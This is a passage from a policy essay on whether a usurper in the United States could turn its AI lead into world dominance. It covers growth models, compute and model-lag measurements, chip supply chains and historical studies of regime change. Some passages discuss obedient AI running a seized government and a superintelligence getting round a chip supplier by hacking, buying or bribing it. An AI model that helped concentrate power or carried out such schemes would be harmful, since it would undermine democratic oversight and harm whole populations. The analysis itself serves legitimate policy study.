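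The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they went on trading with each other, its share would, by the same equation, fall to 10% in ten years. Davidson therefore concludes that a country, or a group of countries that trade with each other, has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

He thinks the United States could get there through its lead in AI, and compares this with Britain's rise from 1% of world output in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The United States now produces a third as much as the rest of the world combined. An eightfold gain in that ratio would bring its share of world output to about 70%. The same gain would take China's share from about 20% to two thirds. Britain's rise took four centuries, so the comparison shows only that shares can grow this much.

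A coalition could start sooner than a single country. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half of world output. An American dictator would have trouble relying on this coalition, because the European Union accounts for about 15% of world output. If it refused to side with him, his bloc's share would fall to about 35%, and he would have to wait for AI to raise America's own share above half.

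No country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut off trade, it would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, already knows. Davidson replies that a country with more than half of world output could withstand the loss. Even if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, the leader would still have its majority and outgrow the others. It could also withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate trade deals that preserved its lead. With output doubling every year or faster, he argues, a period of slower growth would be a small sacrifice for dominance.

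His example spreads the loss evenly, which may understate the leading country's share. If the United States cut itself off and other countries kept buying from ASML, US output would probably fall more than theirs.

### How technology leaks, and who could stop the leak

Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection that inventing something is harder than copying it. Countries behind the frontier have often grown faster than the leader for that reason, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. A graph of performance against computing power, published when OpenAI announced its o1 model, made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Competitors can also buy access to a model and train another one on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

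Commercial interest would spread the technology further. Even with AGI, American companies would need factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of these are in other countries. Davidson imagines American AI instructing German workers on how to build robots with German machines. If several American companies competed for that business, the Germans might keep most of the profit. Either way, the robots would be in Germany, and so would the next generation they helped build.

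To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that its own companies badly want to make. Each sale profits the seller, who has no reason to take into account what foreigners learn from it. Davidson doubts that the United States as it is now would do this. Its companies compete with one another, and many Americans would object to shutting out fellow democracies and making everybody poorer, themselves included, for the sake of domination.

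He names two groups that might do it. He thinks the most likely is the coalition of the United States and its allies, which might extend today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The other is a small group that has staged a coup in the United States. Such a group would probably want power for its own sake, and with obedient AI running the government and much of the economy, it could block any trade that spread the technology.

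The argument so far has been that a usurper inherits whatever lead the country has. If Davidson is right, that lead is also more likely to become worldwide dominance under a usurper, because the companies and voters who would otherwise have let the technology spread abroad no longer have a say. This adds to the case for judging an American seizure so harshly. But the claim has no data behind it, and Davidson says he is most uncertain about diffusion. He doesn't know how strong it would be after AGI, or how much effort it would take to stop.

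The reasoning applies to China as well. Davidson expects American technology to leak because of rival companies and liberal values. The Chinese Communist Party can already order companies not to sell abroad, and it doesn't have to answer to voters who dislike the cost. If China led in AI, its rulers would already have much of the control over trade that American leaders would gain only through a coup. Davidson's argument therefore supports the view that an AI lead is more dangerous under an American dictatorship than under an American democracy, but it does much less to show that the lead is more dangerous under an American dictatorship than under the Chinese government.

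Davidson also considers whether fear of setting a precedent would stop a bloc from trying to outgrow everyone else. Suppose 100 people control equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them join together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might never start, but Davidson thinks they might go ahead anyway. They might accept the risk, as coup plotters do, or use AI to make binding promises never to split. He finds two other reasons most compelling. The bloc might share an ideology while no smaller group within it has one of its own, or a government might be strong enough to keep its own country from splitting. A strong government would favour a usurper, since a dictator with an obedient army has little to fear from a breakaway half of the economy.

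### Whether copying could keep up

In the online discussion of the Forethought post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that Davidson overrates diffusion because people copy technology at human speed. If AI made the leading country's economy and research run 100 times faster, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take apart and imitate a product, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would stop too, because AI systems would have replaced the people who now carry secrets between companies. Kokotajlo thought that even a smaller country could outgrow the world if it got far enough ahead and nobody attacked or blockaded it. His examples were China, or perhaps even Israel, with a six-month lead.

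Davidson answered that other countries would have their own AI, and that copying should speed up as much as inventing does. He pictured China six months behind the United States, with European companies using both countries' systems. He added that spies and hackers probably account for only a small part of diffusion, and that companies would still want to sell.

He conceded that the gap could be large. He estimated that if AI improved itself as quickly as in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having about 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much smarter. Germany then plausibly could not catch up with the help of Chinese AI. But he expected the rapid improvement in software to end, after which Germany would have access to AI almost as good as the best. That might be soon enough if the build-up of factories and robots still had years to go.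 Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial phases to overlap, so that the leader would already have more than half of the useful economy by the time others caught up.

They also disagreed about who would collect the profits. Davidson pointed out that Germany could tax robots built in Germany, and that ASML could hold out for a large share of the gains or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo compared this with colonial times, when Europeans built factories, mines and railways abroad and much of the trade was peaceful. He thought a superintelligence could get round ASML by hacking it, buying it or bribing its staff. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, since such companies keep their secrets on machines with no internet connection and in employees' heads. He took more seriously the suggestion that the leader might sabotage every other project for years, leaving ASML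 with nobody else to deal with.

How much a coup adds to the chance that one country outgrows the rest depends on how easily other countries can copy the leader. If copying is as slow as Kokotajlo thinks, the leading country will pull away whoever governs it, and a coup changes only who holds the power. If copying is so easy that no government could stop it, a usurper couldn't keep the lead either. Davidson's point about coups matters between these two cases, where a determined government could keep a lead that would be lost in a free market.

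### When a lead compounds

A model by the economist Tobias Sytsma lets the strength of diffusion vary. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps widening through the economy's own feedback until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter.

He compares a leader and a follower by the quality of their AI, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Each gap between them is a logarithm, so when a gap doubles, a twofold lead becomes a fourfold one. In the simplest case hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. With simpler letters than Sytsma's, the gaps then change according to

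- yearly change in the technology gap = *a* × technology gap + *b* × deployment gap
- yearly change in the deployment gap = *c* × technology gap + *d* × deployment gap

Diffusion and imitation make *a* and *d* negative, which shrinks the gaps. With *a* at −0.14 and no other effects, a technology lead would halve in about five years. The numbers *b* and *c* widen the gaps, because a country learns from the AI it uses and better AI is easier to put to use. The lead erodes if *a* + *d* is below zero and *a* × *d* is greater than *b* × *c*. Otherwise it compounds.

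Sytsma doesn't discuss changes of government, but his condition can express Davidson's point about coups. Suppose *d* is −0.2 and *b* and *c* are both 0.15, so *b* × *c* is 0.0225. These values are illustrative but lie within Sytsma's ranges.

| How fast technology leaks abroad | *a* × *d* | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Freely (*a* = −0.2) | 0.04 | It erodes |
| Half as fast (*a* = −0.1) | 0.02 | It compounds at 0.8% a year |
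| Not at all (*a* = 0) | 0 | It compounds at 8% a year |

If a usurper halved the leakage, his country's lead would grow instead of shrinking, but it would take about 85 years to double. If he stopped the leakage entirely, the lead would double in less than nine years. Reducing the leakage only partly might therefore bring him very little in his lifetime.

When hardware is scarce, a different loop can take over. The leader's higher income pays for more chips and data centres, which allow more deployment, which improves the technology and raises income again. If *m* is how strongly an income lead feeds hardware investment and *h* is the rate at which a hardware lead fades, the lead compounds when *b* × *m* is greater than *a* × (*h* + *m*). With *a* and *h* both at −0.2 and *m* at 0.05, *b* must be above 0.6. Sytsma calls the result a moat, since the shortage that slows the leader also holds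 back a poorer follower.

He ran the full model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, simulating 20 years each time. The leader started 3 to 24 months ahead, and in half of the runs investment responded slowly. He counted how often the lead eroded and how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year.

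| Head start | Investment | Lead erodes | Hundredfold income gap by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 58.4% |

In the remaining runs, the lead was compounding but still small after 20 years, with the leader's income on average only about 30% higher. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the lead eroded.

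These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend partly on the range Sytsma chose for *a*. He drew it evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, and a positive value means that better AI speeds up its own improvement enough to outrun diffusion. About 62% of the runs therefore had self-reinforcing AI. A hundredfold gap appeared in 2,024 runs, of which 1,942 had self-reinforcing AI. That gap appeared in roughly 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing AI, but in only about 5% of the others. These two rates are more informative than the overall figures because they depend less on how many runs of each kind he included.

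The upper end of that range, 0.50, also depends on Sytsma's assumption that a quarter of the leader's gain in software speed would persist as a gap after diffusion and imitation. He offers no measurement for that quarter, and how much of a lead survives imitation is the question Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about.

The model also gives some idea of how long outsiders would have to respond. In an online summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma put the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI, though some runs took only three, and at about 14.5 years without it. He then tested a policy in which the follower slowed the leader's research and restricted its hardware once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest version prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of runs without self-reinforcing AI, but in only 12% of runs with it. Acting early worked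 better than acting forcefully later. Other countries might therefore have the best chance of containing an American usurper in the first few years, when they would know least about his intentions.

### Could a single company do it?

Davidson also asks whether one AI company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital (factories, machines and buildings). He estimates that the existing capital is worth about 400 trillion dollars, far too much to buy, so the company would have to build machines that build more machines before a competitor caught up with its AI.

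In Davidson's example, the company acquires $1 trillion of such machines and has nine months left. If the machines doubled every month, the company would end with $512 trillion of them. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, which would leave it with only $1.7 trillion. He called the company's success plausible but unlikely.

He later decided he should have started his calculation after AI had finished its burst of self-improvement, when robots might double much faster. In the Forethought discussion he suggested a lead of about six months, 250 billion dollars of machines, and a doubling time that starts at about a month and keeps getting shorter. To grow from 250 billion to more than 400 trillion dollars in six months, the machines would need to double every 17 days on average. He would still bet against the company, though with less confidence than before.

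A company has one advantage over a country because a single management can refuse any sale that helps its rivals. But Davidson expects the government above it to have strong security reasons to step in. A usurper who merged the leading AI company with the state would keep the single management and remove that threat. He might then need much less of the country's cooperation than the idea of a whole country outgrowing the rest suggests.

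### Keeping the lead, and the limits of wealth

A country that had outgrown the world could still lose its lead. Growth based on new technology would end once there was little left to invent, and other countries could then catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, above all solar energy in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth. If a country produced 90% of world output when space resources became usable and claimed 90% of the solar system's energy, it would keep a permanent lead in resources even after others matched its technology.

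It is less clear that a country could use space to gain dominance in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries anticipated the attempt. Davidson suggests that the leader might take more if it could credibly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, or if whoever arrived first could take everything. A usurper who had just broken his own country's constitution would have more trouble making that promise credible.

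Greater wealth may not make nuclear-armed countries obey, just as greater military strength has not. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Davidson that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. He argued that even explosive growth would give Washington little power to coerce such countries as long as they could still strike back with nuclear weapons after being attacked.

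Davidson accepted that his post had overlooked this and gave two replies. The first was that a country that controlled everything beyond the Earth would dominate the long-run future even if Russia and North Korea kept their own territory. The second, which he called more speculative, was that such a large economic lead would bring a technological lead that would probably, at some point, let the leader disable other countries' nuclear forces.

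His first reply changes the meaning of global reach. A usurper who owned the solar system but could not give orders in Moscow or Beijing would not rule the people there, so he would not have the 8.2 billion subjects assumed in the break-even calculation. The second reply concerns matters outside growth models. Sytsma says that a claim about economic advantage is not a claim about the power to compel others by force, and he leaves out alliances as well as armies. Neither he nor Davidson models how a nuclear power would behave as a dictatorship outgrew it.

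## Measurements of which countries lead in AI, and by how much

Davidson and Sytsma had to assume how large a head start the leading country has. Several organisations now try to measure it, some by counting the chips in each country and others by estimating how many months each country's best models trail the world's best. In late 2026 the United States led on both measures, by a very wide margin in chips and by roughly half a year in models.

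### Where the computing power is

Chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into *H100-equivalents*. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit calculations per second by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and production data, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

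The American share of new compute rose from 60% to 63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that passes on Epoch's figures. China received 18% of the chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker.

Ownership is similarly concentrated. By Epoch AI's estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate includes chips abroad, where American companies often build data centres, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Frontier laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent the compute they use. Someone who seized power in Washington would need to control only a few companies, but could not send police to their data centres in other countries.

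China's total compute is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out smuggled chips, which it separately estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's compute. The smuggling estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds.

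ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, tried to estimate all of China's compute. One analyst added up the chips China could have obtained by any route, another worked backwards from what its models need, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a figure they trusted only to within a factor of ten. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million, which would give China about a sixth, though the two figures may not refer to the same month. Epoch AI looked at large clusters in May 2025 and found a similar share for China, 15%, against about three quarters for the United States.

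The United States has several times as much AI compute as China. Writers often cite a ratio of 16 to 1, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* does. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) traces that figure to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and describes it as an advantage in training compute. Epoch's shares of all AI compute imply a ratio of about 7 to 1.

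### How many months behind

Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using this index, it found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores.

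Many other measurements cover *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. These measurements are a fair guide to China because most Chinese companies publish their best models this way. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its earlier estimate was three months and seven points.

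A follower's lag is the time since a leading model first reached the follower's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates it from the index published by the company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. The 3.4 months therefore measure how old GLM-5.2's level of ability was, and its distance from the best model at the time was larger.

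The estimated lag depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave models hacking tasks and simulated networks to attack. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), used benchmarks from five domains and placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning with photographs of half-built furniture.

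| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on the ECI since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on the ECI in early 2026 | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on a range of benchmarks | About 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks from five domains | About 8 months |
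| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

Public tests probably make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also gives a reason for caution, since private testers sometimes access open models through outside providers that may run the models badly.

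Averages can also hide a large gap on the hardest tasks. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took it as proof that China could close the gap quickly, even if American companies pulled ahead again. Within a week, the British and American institutes published a joint test, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It measured how far each model got in turning 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 came closer in a simulated attack on a company network, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps against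 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so those models' scores reflect more capability than the public could use.

These measurements compare only models that outsiders can test, not those that companies are still using internally. When Kimi K3 appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. If an American company works with a model for three months before releasing it, a measured lag of six months understates that company's lead by three months. Chinese companies may hold models back too, which would shrink the understatement. Somebody who seized power in the United States could take over the unreleased models too, so nobody outside the companies can measure the lead that matters most for this question.

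### How China keeps up with fewer chips

80,000 Hours reports that researchers estimate Chinese models should be about 13 months behind American ones based on computing power alone. The observed lag is about six and a half months. The Institute for Progress attributes most of the difference to *distillation*, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba did this with its Claude models, exchanging more than 151 million messages with them in three months. China's embassy has called similar accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that laboratories short of compute can also copy published techniques or invent more efficient ones.

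These figures fit a rule that each doubling of compute is worth about three and a quarter months. By this rule, a sixteenfold compute advantage, which is four doublings, is worth 13 months. 80,000 Hours likens the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which is two doublings, or six and a half months.

The rule gives a rough idea of what Davidson's usurper could gain by stopping American technology from leaking. If he ended distillation, the lead would grow from six and a half months to 13. 80,000 Hours expects about two thirds of China's AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027, some of them bought legally, some smuggled and most of the rest rented. Without those chips, China would have a third as much compute, which would add about five months to the lead. Closing every channel would therefore give him a lead of about a year and a half,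 though this overstates what he could achieve because he could not take back chips already in China. A lead that long would be enough to disarm rivals quickly but probably not to spend years building factories.

An elected government can close some of the same channels. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small amount of compute to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rentals provide a fifth of China's compute and a third of what it can use to train frontier models. For every 10% of the rented compute that the rule stops, China would fall a little more than a month further behind in compute by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk doubts the department will enforce the rule firmly, and warns that an exemption for systems that rank and recommend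 content could become a large loophole.

Davidson predicted this kind of trouble, arguing that American companies would press to sell. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has complained that his company lost the Chinese market because of export controls, and David Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was in the White House. The record so far supports Davidson's view that technology leaks out of a democracy, though a usurper would have to stop companies from doing what the November rule already forbids on paper.

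### What the usurper would inherit

The measurements support the first half of the global-reach premise. Whoever captured the United States would gain control of the largest stock of AI compute and the companies that build the best models. A rival can copy a model but still needs chips to run it, so with models of equal quality the United States could run perhaps seven times as many copies as China. For a ruler who wants AI systems to do the work of officials, soldiers and engineers, the number of copies may matter more than a few months' lead in quality.

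These measurements do not show that the lead is large enough for world domination. The lags of three to eight months match the shorter head starts in Sytsma's simulations. In those simulations, the outcome depended much more on whether AI speeds up its own improvement than on the size of the head start. No benchmark tests whether a country could disable another's nuclear weapons.

China ranks second on nearly every measure in the same figures, and no other autocracy is close. The assumption that an entrenched autocracy would harm only its own people is therefore weakest for China, the most populous autocracy. If Chinese models match today's best American models in about half a year, the Chinese Communist Party will get, after the same delay, any dangerous ability that does not need huge amounts of compute.

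Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that a focus on chips, models and cloud computing overstates the United States' position. It proposes also counting raw materials, energy, communications networks and the devices that connect AI to the physical economy, areas where China is stronger. Heffernan notes that China leads in installing industrial robots and is adding electricity supply for data centres very quickly. Davidson's growth route relies on factories and robots, so these strengths could matter a great deal to it once AI can direct the machines.

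China is losing ground in chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei depends on foreign memory, which export controls now block. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's largest known AI data centre, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

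### The suppliers behind the American lead

The United States designs most AI chips but does not make them. Stanford HAI reports that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the most advanced chip-printing (lithography) machines. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, and the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it.

Replacing these suppliers would take years. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute because new manufacturing capacity takes a long time to build. TSMC has a plant operating in Arizona, but *High stakes in the U.S.-China AI chip race* says it would take a long time before the plant could replace production in Taiwan.

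An embargo on finished chips could quickly weaken the American position. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total stock grows at that rate, a year's production adds one and a half times the existing stock. If the United States held 72% of the stock when its suppliers cut it off, and nobody retired old chips, its share would fall to about 29% after a year.

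| What the suppliers do | American share after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Sell all their chips to other countries | 29% | 12% |
| Make half as many and sell them all to other countries | 41% | 20% |
| Stop making chips | 72% | 72% |

In the first case the United States would lose its majority in about five months, but the suppliers would struggle to carry it out. American companies design the chips and buy most of them, and AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* points out that TSMC relies on equipment from the United States and its allies, which keeps it within the American sphere of influence. Taiwan also looks to Washington for support against Beijing, though a Bloomberg Economics analysis in Insurance Journal (2026) describes growing pressure from mainland China and growing doubt about American help. A war over the island would probably look more like the last row of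 the table, and a usurper who already had the largest lead would keep it.

A Dutch embargo would work more slowly, because TSMC could keep making chips with its existing machines and would feel the loss only when it needed new ones. The quickest pressure on an American dictator would therefore have to come from Taiwan and South Korea, which both rely on American protection. The United States would need these foreign suppliers for years, but whether that restrained him would depend on what their governments dared to do.

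### Whether the lead is growing

The compute gap has widened since 2024, but the gap between models has not clearly widened. The lag on cyber tasks measured by UK AISI fell, and Epoch's estimate of the open-weight lag rose from three months to four, a change too small to count as a trend. Copying seems to have offset China's shortage of chips so far.

Automated AI research could change this. Today a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, but it still needs people to think of them. If AI systems could do that, the number of researchers would depend on chips, so the American advantage in compute would become an advantage in researchers. Distillation would also help followers less, because outsiders cannot query a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research. If progress sped up, the same lag in months would mean a larger gap in capability. If a four-month lag equals eight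 ECI points now, it would equal 16 if progress were twice as fast.

Chip supply might slow this down. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than chip sales. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute still goes to other users, which leaves the laboratories room to expand. Once they use most of it, their compute can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. Automated researchers in both China and the United States would then have to wait for hardware to test their ideas.

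The evidence for automated research in late 2026 was mixed. Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls, wrote that developers increasingly use AI to help train new models, and thought that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted soon. Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. This was only one institute's test, and companies may get more out of tools they have built for themselves. If AI had already been compounding the American lead by mid-2026, the gap between American and Chinese models should have begun to grow, but tests of released models did not clearly show that.

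## Historical studies of what happens when a leading power changes its regime

The counterweight premise is about what would happen to democracy in other countries if someone seized power in Washington. The best evidence for it is historical, since counting chips and testing models can show what the usurper would inherit but not what would happen abroad. Over the last two centuries, great powers have risen, collapsed and changed their systems of government several times, and political scientists have studied what smaller countries did next.

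### How a great power's regime spreads

In *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues that abrupt shifts of power among the leading states, which he calls *hegemonic shocks*, shaped the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism. His later book, *Aftershocks*, covers four of them: the First World War, the Great Depression, the Second World War and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Each time, many countries changed their systems of government within a few years, including some that had little to do with the great powers.

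*Coercion* is the most direct of the three mechanisms he describes. A power that has just won a war can occupy other countries more easily and with less objection than usual, and it tends to install its own kind of government, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe. Through *inducement*, a great power uses aid, trade, military exchanges and diplomatic backing to change what politicians elsewhere stand to gain. The United States used the Marshall Plan, which paid for European recovery after 1945, to reward countries that chose democracy over communism. *Emulation* requires no effort from the great power. People abroad see its success, conclude that its system works, and copy it.

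A power in decline loses all three. When the Soviet Union collapsed, its patronage networks in Africa broke down, and many dictators there lost the support they had relied on.

A seizure of power in the United States would differ from all four shocks, because power would not pass from one country to another. The same armed forces, aid budgets and AI companies would serve a different kind of ruler. On Gunitsky's account, tools that had helped to spread democracy could then be used to spread another form of government.

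In his account, democratic waves recede because the pressure after a shock pushes countries into democracy even where they are poor, ethnically divided or have no experience of it. Once the pressure fades, many slide back. The wave that followed the First World War failed completely, and the African wave of the 1990s failed in part. If American influence has been holding up some democracies that lack strong foundations, those would probably fall first without it.

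### How large the effect is

Gunitsky tested his theory on roughly 7,000 country-years (one country in one year) from 1900 to 2000. He measured democracy with the Polity IV index, which runs from −10 for a full autocracy to 10 for a full democracy. He then estimated how other countries' scores changed when a great power's share of power among the leading states rose or fell. His usual measure of power is CINC, which combines population, industry and military strength. His models control for a country's income and growth, its neighbours' regimes, its own political history and the proportion of democracies in the world.

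The article's supplement, *Robustness Checks*, has estimates for three powers. The table restates them as the change in an average country's Polity score when the power gains one percentage point of share a year for five years. The conversion assumes that he measured shares from 0 to 1, because the estimates would otherwise be larger than the whole Polity scale.

| Power that gains | Change in Polity score | Standard error | Country-years |
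|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.12 | 0.02 | 6,945 |
| Nazi Germany | −0.31 | 0.12 | 521 |
| Soviet Union | −0.24 | 0.04 | 5,830 |

The estimates have the signs the theory predicts. The American estimate is fairly robust. When Gunitsky measured power by economic output in a simpler set of models, the American estimate stayed statistically significant in five out of six versions. The German estimate is much weaker. It comes from a few years and a small number of countries. The supplement calls it significant at the 99% level, but it is about 2.5 times its standard error, slightly below the threshold for an ordinary two-sided test at that level. In a version that uses yearly changes and controls for each country's score in the previous year, the American and Soviet effects are still distinguishable from zero, but the German effect is not.

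Suppose the United States held 30% of the leading states' power and a coup removed all of it from the democracies' total in one year. Averaged over five years, that is a loss of six percentage points a year. The American estimate then implies that the average country would fall by 0.7 points on the 20-point Polity scale. The German estimate, applied to a dictatorship that gains the same share, implies a fall of 1.9 points. Both are modest average changes, though they could reflect a total collapse of democracy in a few countries and no change in most. They are also rough, because the estimates come mostly from gradual shifts and this one would be sudden.

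The 7,000 observations make the evidence look stronger than it is. America's share of power has one value a year, the same for every country, so a century gives about a hundred values. Most of the large movements come from the same four shocks. Gunitsky's standard errors allow for the similarity of a country's scores over time, but this does not solve the problem of having so few shocks.

### What changes when the dominant power is a democracy

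Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, comes closer to the case of a captured democracy, because he classifies periods by the great powers' own regimes and alliances. Richer countries are more often democratic, and he asks whether the strength of that link depends on who dominates the world. His data cover sovereign states from 1820 to 2000, mostly at ten-year intervals, with Polity scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

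He distinguishes four kinds of international order. Under *authoritarian hegemony*, autocracies dominate and cooperate, with no liberal superpower to oppose them. In a *polarized* order, democratic and authoritarian powers form opposing camps. In a *neutral* order, alliances cut across regime type, as when republican France allied with the Russian tsar. In a *democratic* order, all the great powers are democracies. The third column of the table gives his estimate of how strongly income affects democracy. The last column shows the effect of income rising from 1,000 to 12,000 dollars a head, which is that estimate multiplied by the logarithm of 12.

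| Order | Years | Effect of income | Change in democracy score when income rises twelvefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 1918–1932, 1991–2000 | 0.172 | +0.43 |
| Polarized | 1933–1990 | 0.104 | +0.26 |
| Neutral | 1849–1917 | 0.081 | +0.20 |
| Authoritarian hegemony | 1800–1848 | −0.027 | −0.07 |

Boix's own figures are further apart, at 0.5 under a democratic order and 0.15 under a neutral or polarized one. On either set of figures, economic growth did far more for democracy when democracies were dominant.

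His explanation is that a great power cares which governments its smaller allies have. Dictators prefer fellow dictators, partly because a free election might bring in a government that changes sides, and partly because a democracy next door can encourage opposition at home. After 1815 the Holy Alliance of European monarchies crushed liberal revolts in Naples, Piedmont, Spain, Poland and elsewhere. Belgium was the exception because Britain signed a convention with France to protect it.

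Voters in a democratic great power like to see democracy abroad, but their government also fears that a poor and divided country will fall to revolutionaries who side with a rival. When it has no serious rival, it fears this less and is freer to support democracy. During the Cold War, the United States backed many dictators in poor countries and became more supportive of democracy as countries grew richer. In South Korea, it preferred the authoritarian status quo during the crisis of 1979–80 because it feared another Iran, but it strongly supported the transition to democracy in 1987.

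Boix's estimates for alliances fit this account. Alliance with the United States made a transition to democracy more likely. It also made democracies less likely to break down, except during the Cold War, when it made breakdown more likely (the net effect was 0.074 − 0.120 = −0.046, where a positive number means fewer breakdowns).

This weakens the counterweight premise in one respect. If the United States now faces China much as it once faced the Soviet Union, it will probably support democracy less consistently than it did in the 1990s, so the world would have less to lose from an American dictatorship. The right comparison is then between authoritarian hegemony (−0.027) and the polarized order (0.104), rather than the democratic order (0.172).

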